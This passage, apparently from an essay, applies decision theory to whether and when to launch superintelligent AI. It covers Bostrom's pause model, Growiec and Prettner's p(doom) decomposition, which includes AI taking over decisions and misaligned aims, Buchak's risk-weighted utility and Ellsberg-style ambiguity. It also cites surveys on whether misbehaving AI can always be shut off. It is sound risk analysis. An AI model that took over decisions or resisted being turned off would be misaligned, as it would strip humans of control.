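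The curve is much sharper on the view that a human life is like a cup that is full after about 70 years, so that later years add almost nothing. Bostrom accepts that this view would justify much longer delays, but thinks people hold it mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people still value their lives, but it is little evidence of how someone aged 700 would value another century, and the large numbers in the model come from such centuries. The reversal in Jones's model also depends on whether extra years keep their value, because a limit on the value of a long life would reduce the value of extra years just as the limit on utility reduces the value of extra consumption.

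Bostrom argues that prioritarianism, which gives priority to the worse off, favours an earlier launch, though the paper attaches no figures to the claim. Sick, old and poor people have less to lose and more to gain from the gamble, and many of them will not live long enough to take it later at better odds. The conclusion depends partly on who counts as worse off. If people are better off for having already lived many years, priority shifts to the young, who have more time to wait. Bostrom objects to that measure with the example of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will each die at 30 without a treatment, when only one dose exists. The 10-year-old does not seem to have the stronger claim just because he has lived fewer years so far.

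The most detailed version of the model separates the years before a superintelligence is ready from a pause afterward. During the pause, researchers can study the real system, so safety improves fastest at the start. In one scenario, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. The best pause lasts 1.3 years if an immediate launch would carry a 20% or 50% risk, and 6.3 years if it would carry an 80% risk. Bostrom recommends moving quickly until such a system exists and then pausing briefly, but warns that a badly run pause could drive the work into secret or military projects, or become permanent. In his view, a pause by the leading developer alone carries less of this danger because it ends once a competitor catches up.

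### Future generations and the 97% deal

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves an analysis that includes future generations for later work. This restriction affects the timing more than anything else. Each year of waiting uses up a noticeable part of the time that people now alive have left, but over thousands of years of human history the same delay is a very small loss, while extinction would end that history. In the example with a starting risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year, the planner launches after 9.4 years at a risk of 19%. Waiting 30 years would bring the risk down to about 2%, and a planner who cared equally about all future people would almost certainly wait. Bostrom acknowledges this and cites his earlier paper, in which he argued that very long delays could be best from that perspective if they made extinction less likely.

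A second objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom lets the risk of extinction stand for the expected share of the population that the launch kills. One deal might offer a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone gains 1,400 years. In another, a lottery picks 97% of humanity to be killed, and the remaining 3% gain 1,400 years. Both deals give each person the same prospects and raise life expectancy from 40 years to 42. Most people would find the second deal monstrous, but it leaves more than 200 million survivors who could have descendants, while the first will probably leave nobody. Anyone who gives even slight weight to future generations therefore has a reason to think the first deal is even worse.

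The objection applies at any level of risk. A planner who launches at a 19% risk of extinction has to regard killing 19% of humanity to benefit the rest as just as good as launching. A defender of the model can point out that the 97% threshold describes what raises life expectancy, not what is permissible, and that more realistic assumptions lower it, but a lower threshold does not remove the objection.

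Other replies are stronger. Deliberately killing people may be wrong in a way that exposing everyone to a shared danger is not, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. Someone who cares about equality might also prefer the first deal because everyone in it has the same fate, whereas the lottery gives a few people immense lifespans and leaves the rest with nothing. These replies may justify the gamble, but anyone who relies on them accepts that life expectancy alone cannot.

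Jones also treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, and notes that many people's instincts go against this. The reason may be evolutionary, since a family or a species can recover through reproduction if some of its members die, but not if all of them die at once. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, suggest on these grounds that people may accept more risk to their own lives than humanity should accept to its survival.

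### Near-zero tolerance, and where it comes from

Growiec and Prettner reach far more cautious conclusions than either Jones or Bostrom. They divide the probability of doom (their "p(doom)") into four steps: the arrival of AI that can do all economically valuable work, its takeover of important decisions, a mismatch between its aims and human interests, and, if its aims are good at first, a failure to correct them when circumstances change. A person who gives each step a probability of one half arrives at 19%, because

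0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

They then ask how large a risk of immediate extinction a planner would accept in exchange for growth of 30% a year instead of 1.75%, with later years discounted by 3% a year. The planner would accept a risk of 45% at γ = 1, 0.28% at γ = 1.5, which they consider realistic, and about one in 87,000 at γ = 2. If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner with γ = 1.5 would accept the AI only if humanity had at least 196 years left. If the danger kept rising with consumption, that planner would essentially never accept the AI.

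The assumed value of life contributes as much as the curvature of utility to the fall from 45% to 0.28%. In this model, utility is zero at the minimum consumption needed for survival, and the published results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, the minimum would be less than a dollar a year, which is too little to survive on. At γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, or about $17 million, compared with $250,000 in the evidence that Jones uses. The last column of this table repeats the calculation with Jones's figure of six years of consumption. The numbers in that column are not from either paper.

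| γ | Accepted risk, as published | Accepted risk if a year of life is worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

A planner with γ = 1.5 still refuses a 19% chance of doom, but would accept the 5% or 10% that some forecasters have given. So the claim that a realistic planner tolerates almost no risk is not well supported.

The results on spending are more robust. Even with log utility, Growiec and Prettner find that a planner would permanently give up 87.5% of annual consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, the figure is still about 80%. This sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds, because in an economy that grows by 30% a year it sets living standards back by about seven years. The same planner would accept a 45% risk if there were no other way to get the growth, but would spend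 most of the proceeds on reducing the risk if that were possible. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, and that conclusion does not depend on a high value of γ.

### When the safe option is bleak

In all these models the alternative to the gamble is an ordinary human future, with today's living standards or better. A steady bleak order is a different alternative, and it can change the effect of curvature. The following calculation, which is not in Jones's paper, uses his functions, u = 6 + ln c and u = 7 − 1/c. The gamble leads either to a good outcome or to extinction, which has a utility of 0. A chooser takes it if the chance of the good outcome is greater than

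u(safe option) / u(good outcome).

Suppose the good outcome is consumption of 55 times today's level, as in the log case of Jones's first table. Its utility is 10.0 on the log function and 6.98 at γ = 2. If the safe option is today's consumption, which has a utility of 6 on both functions, the chooser needs a 60% chance of success to take the gamble with log utility and an 86% chance at γ = 2. If the safe option is instead a bleak order in which people consume a sixth of what they do today, its utility is 4.2 on the log function but only 1 at γ = 2, and the required chances fall to 42% and 14% respectively.

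| Safe option | Good outcome | Chance needed, log utility | Chance needed, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's consumption | 55 times today's | 60% | 86% |
| Half of today's | 55 times today's | 53% | 72% |
| One sixth of today's | 55 times today's | 42% | 14% |
| Half of today's | Today's consumption | 88% | 83% |
| One sixth of today's | Today's consumption | 70% | 17% |

More curvature therefore favours the gamble once the safe option is bleak enough. With the 55-fold prize, this happens when the safe option falls below about 27% of today's consumption. A sharply curved utility function makes great wealth worth little more than comfort, which is a reason to refuse the gamble, but it also makes deprivation much worse than comfort, which is a reason to take it. In the running example, the volatile world offers a 20% chance of recovery. If the only other outcome were extinction, the chooser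 with γ = 2 would accept the gamble, but the chooser with log utility would not.

This is consistent with the previous section, where a sharper curve always counted against the volatile world. There, the bleak order had a value of 10 and extinction a value of 0 before the curve was applied, whereas here the curve itself determines how good a bleak life is compared with death. Life stops being worth living at about a four-hundredth of today's consumption with log utility, a seventh when γ is 2, and 28% when γ is 3. A chooser with a γ of 3 would therefore prefer certain extinction to the bleak order at one sixth of today's consumption.

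The 14% figure deserves little trust. Jones notes that American living standards are about 50 times those of the least developed countries, where people live not much better than most humans did for most of history. At γ = 2, all those lives would be worse than death, which is hard to believe. He also warns that a year of life must never be worth less than the consumption it contains. At γ = 2, the function breaks that rule below about 29% of today's consumption, just before the switch occurs. The switch would not occur under Growiec and Prettner's calibration, which puts a sixth of today's consumption thousands of times above the point where life loses its value. At γ = 2, their planner would need a chance of success above 99.9% to leave the bleak order.

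The rows in which success only restores today's consumption are more reliable. A chooser who has half of today's consumption and could regain the rest needs an 88% chance of success with log utility and an 83% chance at γ = 2, and neither function gives implausible values at that level. The difference is small, but log utility requires the higher chance for any bleak order below today's standard. These figures leave out lasting suffering, which accounted for most of the caution in the running example and would raise the chance every chooser needs.

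## Risk-weighted expected utility: giving worse outcomes more weight

Two people could agree on how likely every outcome in the volatile world is, and on how good or bad each would be, but disagree about whether to enter it. Under expected utility theory, at least one of them must be irrational, because the same probabilities and utilities always produce the same ranking. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak argues that both can be rational. Beliefs settle how likely an outcome is and desires settle how good it is, but neither settles how much risk of something worse a person should accept for a chance of something better. One person may want to be sure of a tolerable result, while another may want to keep an excellent one possible.

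Buchak's examples are Alice and Bob, who would both rather have $50 than an even chance of $0 or $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he doesn't want to risk ending up with nothing. The diminishing value of extra money explains Alice's choice well. Expected utility theory has to give Bob a concave utility function too to represent his choice, although he doesn't value money that way.

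Many economists and philosophers would see no problem here, because they treat utility as a number constructed from a person's choices rather than a measure of how much the person wants something. Buchak replies that reasons like Bob's also lead to sets of choices that no utility function can represent.

### The Allais preferences

The most famous set comes from Maurice Allais. According to Mongin (2019), Allais discovered his paradox in 1952, and theorists at first thought it little more than a curiosity. It later became a central reason for developing alternatives to expected utility theory. One version uses four gambles on a lottery in which the organiser draws one of 100 tickets at random.

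| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Most people prefer A to B, because A guarantees a million dollars and B might leave them with nothing. Most also prefer D to C, because they will probably win nothing either way, and D offers a prize five times as large with only a slightly lower chance of winning (10% instead of 11%).

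Let the utility of $0 be 0, the utility of $1 million be 1, and the utility of $5 million be v. An expected utility maximiser who prefers A to B must have

1 > 0.89 + 0.10v, so v < 1.1.

Preferring D to C requires

0.10v > 0.11, so v > 1.1.

No value of v satisfies both conditions. Making the utility function more or less concave only changes v, so it can't help.

### Building the score from the worst outcome upwards

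Expected value can be calculated in steps, starting from the worst outcome. The volatile world guarantees a value of at least −100. It has a 95% chance of reaching at least 0, which is a gain of 100, and a 20% chance of reaching 100, which is a further gain of 100. The total is

−100 + 0.95 × 100 + 0.20 × 100 = 15,

the same answer as before. Risk-weighted expected utility (REU) keeps these steps but changes the weights on the gains:

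REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

Here u₁ is the utility of the worst outcome, u₂ that of the next worst, and so on, while P₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂. The risk function r turns each such probability into a weight. It must give 0 for a probability of 0 and 1 for a probability of 1, and it must never fall as the probability rises. (This r is unrelated to the r in Bostrom's model, which was a rate of progress.)

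If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A risk-avoidant chooser has a convex risk function, whose graph gets steeper as the probability rises. With r(p) = p², for example, a 50% chance of a gain gets a weight of only 25%. At the extreme, a chooser who gives no weight to any gain that isn't certain picks the option with the best worst case. A concave risk function gives a gain more weight than its probability, which favours long shots.

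A convex function can represent the Allais preferences because it gives extra weight to the last step to certainty. With r(p) = p², raising the chance of a prize from 99% to 100% adds 0.0199 to its weight, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds only 0.0021. If v is 2, gamble A scores 1 and B 0.9901, while D scores 0.02 and C 0.0121. Any v between 1.21 and 2.99 gives the same preferences.

The formula also avoids the absurd results of penalising variance. Since r never falls as probability rises, moving probability to a better outcome never lowers the score, and a gamble can't score below its worst outcome or above its best.

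By the 1980s, economists had developed theories of this kind, which they call rank-dependent. John Quiggin's version takes the probabilities as given. Another, by David Schmeidler and Itzhak Gilboa, assigns weights to events directly, without a separate measure of how likely the chooser thinks they are. Buchak's version represents beliefs and weights separately. *Buchak on risk and rationality*, a blog post introducing her theory, describes the theorem behind it, which says that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, those preferences determine one probability function, one risk function, and a utility function that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

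### The two AI futures again

A simple family of risk functions is r(p) = p^k, where a higher k means more caution. Taking the values in the running example as utilities, the volatile world scores

−100 + 100 × 0.95^k + 100 × 0.20^k.

The steady bleak order's score equals its value at every k, because none of its possible outcomes is better than its worst. The last column of the table shows the results if life under that order is somewhat worse than extinction.

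| k | Score of the volatile world | Choice if the steady order is worth 10 | Choice if the steady order is worth −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | Volatile world | Volatile world |
| 1.15 | 10 | About level | Volatile world |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | Steady order | Volatile world |
| 2 | −5.75 | Steady order | Volatile world |
| 2.47 | −10 | Steady order | About level |
| 3 | −13.5 | Steady order | Steady order |

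Even a slightly cautious person would refuse the volatile world when the steady order is worth 10. For sums small enough that each dollar matters equally, a person with k = 1.15 would risk losing $100 on a fair coin flip for a chance to win about $122. A person with k = 2 would require a possible win of $300. Samuelson's colleague, who refused to risk $100 for an equal chance of $200, would need a k of at least 1.58. At k = 1.58, the volatile world has a score of about 0, no better than certain extinction.

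The score falls mostly because recovery gets less weight. At k = 2 that weight is 4% instead of 20%, which lowers the score by 16 points. The weight on lasting suffering rises from 5% to 9.75%, which lowers it by another 4.75. The small chance of suffering still affects the choice. If that chance were added to the chance of extinction instead, the chooser would accept the gamble until k reached about 1.43, the level at which they would demand $170 on the coin toss.

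When the steady order is worth −10, everyone with a k between 1.15 and 2.47 switches to the volatile world. They had chosen the steady order because it protected them from extinction, but they now consider it worse than extinction. More cautious people, with a k above 2.47, choose the steady order because the volatile world could still end at −100. Someone with k = 3 gives that outcome a weight of 14%, nearly three times its probability.

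### Why a convex risk function is not a concave utility function

Unlike a concave utility function, a convex risk function doesn't change the value of outcomes. It gives less weight to gains that the chooser might not get. Someone can therefore believe that ten times as many good lives are ten times as valuable, and still refuse to risk a modest future for a chance at them.

Expected utility theory rules out this attitude because it requires indifference between any two gambles with the same average utility. Buchak's theory allows a person to be risk-averse about utility itself, which happens exactly when their risk function is convex. The two kinds of caution can also occur together. A planner might apply a concave function to each person's consumption, add up the results, and then apply a convex risk function to the probabilities of different totals.

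The difference affects several objections to concave utility. Adding a known amount of value to every outcome adds the same amount to every score, so the happiness of the ancient Egyptians doesn't change the choice. Multiplying all the values by ten multiplies all the scores by ten, which removes Rabin's problem with small bets. If each dollar matters equally, a person with a k just above 1.07 refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, but accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $1,110.

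But risk-avoidance doesn't protect a chooser from the devil who trades a year of life for ever larger and less likely prizes. At k = 2, each swap multiplies the prize by ten and its weight by 0.998, so the chooser accepts every one.

Armendt doubts that people should have the same attitude to risk whatever the stakes. He compares a gamble between gaining and losing 10 units of utility with one between gaining and losing a billion, where the loss is something like a slow death by torture. Buchak's theory applies the same risk function to both. Armendt likens this to a traffic law that lets drivers depart from the speed limit however they like, as long as they do it the same way on every road. It is hard to see what would justify requiring that consistency.

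One possible defence is that a person with different risk functions for different kinds of choice would have trouble comparing gambles of different kinds. Armendt considers this but is not convinced that varying one's caution with the stakes amounts to following several different rules. If he is right, a person's response to a $100 coin toss is weak evidence about the k they should use when the stakes include extinction.

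### The sure-thing principle

The Allais preferences violate a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage made part of his foundation for expected utility theory. Briggs (2015), in a review of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality*, explains that if two options have the same results when some event occurs, a person's preference between them should match the preference they would have given that the event does not occur. In the lottery, A and B have the same results on tickets 12–100, and so do C and D. On tickets 1–11, A is identical to C, and B is identical to D. By this rule, anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

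In an invented case using the AI futures, there is an 80% chance that nothing people do will make any difference. In the remaining 20%, they can accept a steady order worth 10 or take a gamble with a 40% chance of flourishing and a 60% chance of extinction. They must decide before they know whether their decision will matter. The table gives the scores for a chooser with k = 2.

| What happens if the decision makes no difference | Score for accepting the steady order | Score for taking the gamble |
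|---|---|---|
| The steady order arrives anyway | 10 | 8.3 |
| Extinction happens anyway | 0.40 | 0.64 |

The chooser refuses the gamble in the first row and takes it in the second. An expected utility maximiser would take it in both, because its expected utility is 6 higher than that of refusing.

Savage's side argues that events in which both options lead to the same outcome can't be a reason to prefer either option. The argument looks even stronger if the chooser is told that the decision matters. The gamble then scores 16 against 10, so the chooser takes it. In the first row, then, the chooser refuses a gamble that they would accept if they learned the choice mattered, and would have no reason to regret if it didn't.

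Buchak's side replies that the other 80% of cases affect what the gamble puts at risk. In the first row, accepting the steady order guarantees survival, and the gamble introduces a 12% chance of extinction. In the second, extinction is already at least 80% likely, and the gamble raises the probability to 92%. A person who cares about a guaranteed minimum has a reason to treat these cases differently. As Briggs explains, Buchak still accepts weaker principles, including the rule that an option is better if it has better results in every possible circumstance. None of these implies Savage's principle.

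The popularity of the Allais preferences doesn't settle whether they are rational. Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, remarks that a mismatch between Savage's theory and actual practice may be irrelevant to how people ought to choose. It would be stronger evidence if people kept their preferences after hearing the case against them, and Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, cites experiments on this. In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon gave people the Allais choice problems and then asked which of two prepared arguments was more logical. About 40% showed the Allais preferences in each of two experiments. In the first, 80% of all the participants preferred the argument for those preferences to the argument for Savage's principle. In the second, which described the options less numerically, 50% did. Many people evidently find the reasoning attractive, including some who don't choose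 that way, but the drop from 80% to 50% suggests that their judgement depends on how the options are described.

Some of them may also have other reasons. The philosopher James Joyce attributes the Allais preferences to an exaggerated fear of losses, combined with a tendency to treat the million dollars as already won when it is certain. Buchak and Joyce both consider that combination irrational. Adam Oliver tested for the Allais pattern in 2003, using health outcomes instead of money. Of his 38 participants, 14 showed the pattern, and seven of those explained both choices. Two gave reasons like Buchak's, two gave reasons like Joyce's, and three mixed them. The sample is far too small to show which explanation is more common.

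Joyce also argues that risk-avoidant people can turn down a sure gain. Suppose Jacob has k = 2 and values each dollar equally. One bookmaker offers to sell him, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if an event with a 30% probability occurs. Another offers him 50 cents to issue an identical ticket. Jacob values the first ticket at 9 cents and would want 51 cents to issue the second, so he refuses both offers if he considers them separately. Accepting both would have given him 40 cents with no risk.

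Buchak replies that Jacob should consider the two offers together if he knows both are coming. Buying the first ticket removes the risk from issuing the second, so he will accept both. If he doesn't expect the second offer, he has made no mistake by his own standards. The reply works, but it means a risk-avoidant person can't judge a bet without knowing what other bets will follow. Choices spread over time raise further difficulties, such as a willingness to pay to avoid information.

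### Putting the caution into the outcomes

Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, defends the orthodox theory in a different way. He accepts the preferences that Buchak wants to allow, and argues that expected utility theory can represent all of them if it describes the outcomes more fully. The blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) sets out the method, which assigns utility to an outcome together with the option that produced it. Flourishing that was certain can therefore have a different utility from flourishing that resulted from a gamble.

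To find the new utilities, divide the weight that the risk function gives to each outcome by its probability, and multiply the outcome's old utility by the result. At k = 2, flourishing in the volatile world has a weight of 0.04 and a probability of 0.20, so its utility falls from 100 to 20. Lasting suffering has a weight of 0.0975 and a probability of 0.05, so its utility falls from −100 to −195. Extinction remains at 0. The ordinary expected utility is then

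0.20 × 20 + 0.75 × 0 + 0.05 × (−195) = −5.75,

exactly the risk-weighted score.

Pettigrew requires a single risk function to generate all the new utilities. Without this requirement, a theorist could make any set of preferences look like expected utility maximisation by letting each outcome's utility vary from option to option. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak accepts that the requirement solves this problem but objects that the new utilities mix two attitudes into a number with no clear meaning. As evidence, Buchak points out that the order of the new utilities depends on where the original scale has its zero, which ought to be arbitrary. The running example has the same problem. The following table compares the original scale with one that sets lasting suffering at 0.

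| Outcome in the volatile world | Original value | New utility | Value with suffering at 0 | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting suffering | −100 | −195 | 0 | 0 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 100 | 115 |
| Flourishing | 100 | 20 | 200 | 40 |

The steady order comes out ahead by the same margin in both versions. But on the original scale, reaching flourishing through the gamble is better than dying out through it, and on the shifted scale it is worse. So the new utilities can't measure how good the outcomes are.

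The blog post defends the general idea by pointing out that people care how an outcome came about. The philosopher Bernard Williams held that a person may reasonably think it worse to kill someone than for another person to kill the same victim. That is plausible for killing, but harder to apply to humanity's prospects. People in a flourishing world would not be four-fifths worse off because their ancestors had only a 20% chance of reaching it.

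Both descriptions lead to the same choice between the two futures, but a cautious person has to defend that choice differently under each. They have to defend a way of weighing chances under Buchak's description, and the claim that the same future is worth less when it was unlikely under Pettigrew's.

Pettigrew also has an argument that favours ordinary expected utility with the original values. It treats the value someone puts on an option as an estimate of what the option will turn out to be worth. Suppose one bet pays 100 on heads, another pays 100 on tails, and both otherwise pay nothing. An expected utility maximiser values each at 50, and a chooser with k = 2 values each at 25. One bet will turn out to be worth 100 and the other 0, so the squared errors add up to 5,000 for the first person and 6,250 for the second. The expected utility maximiser's estimates are therefore closer to the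 truth however the coin lands.

Buchak replies that the purpose of valuing options is to rank them, and that a risk-avoidant person cares more about errors when the true value is low. Adding up squared errors with equal weight assumes the risk neutrality that is in dispute. But Buchak concedes that a risk-avoidant person's valuations can't be accurate estimates in the ordinary sense.

### When each outcome is itself a gamble

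A million dollars is not valuable for its own sake, and someone who wins it may still fall ill or lose the money. The philosophers Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2017 that this undermines the best example for Buchak's theory. Under expected utility theory, a person can replace such a prize with its average utility and get the same answer. Under Buchak's theory, that shortcut can give the wrong answer because the risk function has to apply to the final outcomes.

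Thoma and Weisberg therefore replaced each Allais prize with a bell curve of possible results, centred on utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for $0, $1 million and $5 million. Gamble A then loses its special appeal because it no longer guarantees anything. As Buchak reports in the 2017 replies, no risk function of the form p^k produces the Allais preferences if the curves have a standard deviation of 0.2 or more. With a standard deviation of 0.1, values of k from 2.05 to 2.9 produce them, but curves this narrow imply that a person is practically certain to have a better life with the million than without it, which is too confident.

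Buchak's first defence is to change the shape of the curves. A large sum makes the worst results much less likely, so the curve for $1 million should have a long tail on the left only, and the curve for $0 a long tail on the right. If $5 million is also only 1.3 times as good as $1 million, k = 2 again produces the Allais preferences, even with the curves' width parameter set as high as 0.17. This helps less than the 0.17 suggests, because skewing a bell curve also narrows it, and the standard deviation of these curves is only about 0.11. With these curves, the chance that a millionaire's life turns out no better than the average life without the money is around one in three million.

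Buchak's other reply is that people take the Allais choices at face value and treat the million as a guaranteed good. Their reasoning is sound for the choice they imagine, and the theory represents it. If they really face the more complicated choice, they are misapplying it. This reply protects the claim that the reasoning is coherent, and experiments that found Allais preferences about health support it, because health is closer to being valuable in itself. The reply is less helpful to anyone applying the theory to real decisions, where hardly anything is guaranteed.

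The steady bleak order is an example. It scores 10 at every k only because the running example treats it as a single outcome. Suppose instead that life under it might turn out to be worth 40 or −20, with equal chances. The average is still 10, so an expected utility maximiser notices no change. For a risk-avoidant chooser, its score becomes

−20 + 60 × 0.5^k,

which is 1.2 at k = 1.5, slightly less than the volatile world's 1.5. The chooser now prefers the volatile world until k reaches about 1.58, instead of 1.15. On the coin toss, that is the difference between demanding $122 and demanding $200 before risking $100. Much of the case for the steady order therefore depends on how confident people can be that a ruler with no rivals would go on treating them in the same way.

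## Ambiguity aversion: choosing when the probabilities are unknown

Risk-weighted expected utility changes how much a probability counts, but it still needs a probability to start from. Someone could reasonably ask why the volatile world's chance of recovery is 20% and not 5% or 35%. Decision theorists call uncertainty about which probabilities are right "ambiguity". A person who prefers a bet with known odds to a similar bet with unknown odds is ambiguity-averse.

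### Ellsberg's urns

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) gives the standard examples. In one, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person chooses first between a bet on red and a bet on black, then between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "black or yellow".

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
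|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People typically choose red over black, and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, a survey by Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), gives the usual explanation that people prefer to know their chance of winning. That chance is one third for red and two thirds for "black or yellow", but for black alone it could be anything from zero to two thirds.

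No single set of probabilities fits these choices. Preferring red to black implies that red is more likely, and preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies that black is more likely. A different utility function would not explain the choices, since every bet pays either $100 or nothing. Adding a risk function would not explain them either, because a larger chance of a prize would still rank at least as high as a smaller chance of the same prize. The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, as the Allais preferences do, because the two bets in each pair pay the same on yellow.

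Ellsberg's other example has two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the urn with the known proportion. Thinking that red is unlikely in the unknown urn can't explain this preference, because it should make them eager to bet on black there.

Ellsberg described these choices as deliberate and orderly, and held that many reasonable people do not want to follow Savage's rules in such cases. Earlier economists had disagreed about whether people can always estimate a probability. Economists often credit Frank Knight with separating risk from uncertainty, but according to Machina and Siniscalchi, he thought that people facing a one-time event would form an estimate and act on it as they would on any other probability. John Maynard Keynes thought that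 on some walks the chance of rain was neither greater than, less than, nor equal to one half. The choice between two AI futures is a one-time event, so on Knight's view people would make a rough estimate and act on it.

### Why the odds of an AI catastrophe are ambiguous

Ellsberg wrote that ambiguity depends on the amount, type, reliability and "unanimity" of the available information. Information about AI catastrophe is poor in all four respects. Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 that asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and at 10% if it is rapid.

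Median estimates of AI risk leave out much of the disagreement. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, including 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, 46% from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. It also concludes that no objective probability is available. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares those figures with the audience's answers before a Harvard event, which had a mean of 50.5%. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most, so the gap doesn't show that expert opinion has changed.

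Some of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include lesser disasters. Forecasters also choose different time frames, or none. Better wording would remove these differences but not others. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of beliefs, one that AI is a controllable tool and the other that it is an uncontrollable agent. When asked whether people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, safety researchers averaged 1.3 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and other academics averaged 2.9.

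Only about ten safety researchers took part, and only a tenth of the people invited replied, so the survey can't show how large each group is. But it suggests that experts' estimates differ because the experts hold different views of what AI is, not because of random error around one true figure. Buchak describes a similar problem in climate science. If three plausible models give three probabilities for a drastic rise in sea level, scientists usually report the range or all three figures, not just their average.

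These surveys ask about catastrophe in general, but the choice in the running example depends on the chances of recovery, extinction and lasting suffering if several AI systems compete or fight. Estimates of those chances are even harder to find, and the plausible range should be at least as wide as the range of survey answers.

### Three rules for a set of probabilities

A probability function gives every possible outcome a probability. Someone who can't settle on one function can work with a set of them. The following table shows two such functions for the volatile world, both invented for illustration.

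| Candidate odds | Recovery (100) | Extinction (0) | Lasting suffering (−100) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 5% | 86% | 9% | −4 |
| Optimistic | 35% | 64% | 1% | 34 |

An equal mixture of the two gives the original probabilities of 20%, 75% and 5%, with an expected value of 15. The steady bleak order is still worth 10 for certain.

The most cautious of the three rules, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, ranks each option by its lowest expected value:

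V = min EU_P, for all P in the set C.

Here C is the set of probability functions and EU_P is the option's expected utility under the function P. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, call this rule the most popular model of ambiguity. The volatile world scores −4, so the chooser takes the steady order. The rule is less extreme than looking only at the worst possible outcome, which would give the volatile world −100. It also reproduces Ellsberg's choices. The chooser prefers red, with an expected payoff of $33.33, to black, whose lowest expected payoff is zero. The chooser also prefers "black or yellow", with an expected payoff of $66.67, to "red or yellow", whose lowest is $33.33.

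A more flexible rule mixes the lowest and highest expected values:

V = (1 − α) × lowest + α × highest.

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the highest expected value. A chooser with α below one half is ambiguity-averse, although some authors define α the other way round. The volatile world now scores

(1 − α) × (−4) + α × 34 = −4 + 38α,

which is less than 10 when α is below about 0.37. A mildly ambiguity-averse person, with α at 0.45 for example, would therefore still enter the volatile world. In Ellsberg's urn, any α below one half produces the usual choices.

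Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed the smooth model in 2005. It uses every candidate, not only the extremes. The chooser gives each candidate a weight μ for how plausible it is, and applies a function φ to the expected utility it implies:

V = μ₁φ(EU₁) + μ₂φ(EU₂) + … + μₙφ(EUₙ).

If φ is a straight line, this is the same as averaging the candidates. If φ is concave, a candidate with a low expected value lowers the score by more than an equally plausible one with a high expected value raises it. For example, suppose the chooser finds the two candidates equally plausible and uses the exponential form φ(v) = (1 − e^(−θv))/θ, where a higher θ means more aversion to ambiguity.

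| θ | Certainty equivalent of the volatile world |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 15.0 |
| 0.01 | 13.2 |
| 0.029 | 10.0 |
| 0.05 | 7.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 |
| Extremely large | −4.0 |

The curve has the same shape as the exponential utility function, but it applies to the expected value under each candidate, not to the outcomes. A chooser who knew the odds would have only one candidate, so θ would make no difference.

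Buchak treats attitudes to risk and to ambiguity as independent. A chooser can apply both by calculating the risk-weighted score under each candidate probability distribution, then averaging the lowest and highest scores with weight α on the highest. With the risk function r(p) = p^k, even slight risk-avoidance changes the result. At k = 1.15, where the volatile world scored about the same as the steady order under the original odds, the volatile world's lowest and highest scores are −7.1 and 28.8, and the chooser needs an α of at least 0.48 to accept it. At k = 2, the scores are −16.9 and 10.3, and the required α rises to 0.99.

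### When the steady order is ambiguous too

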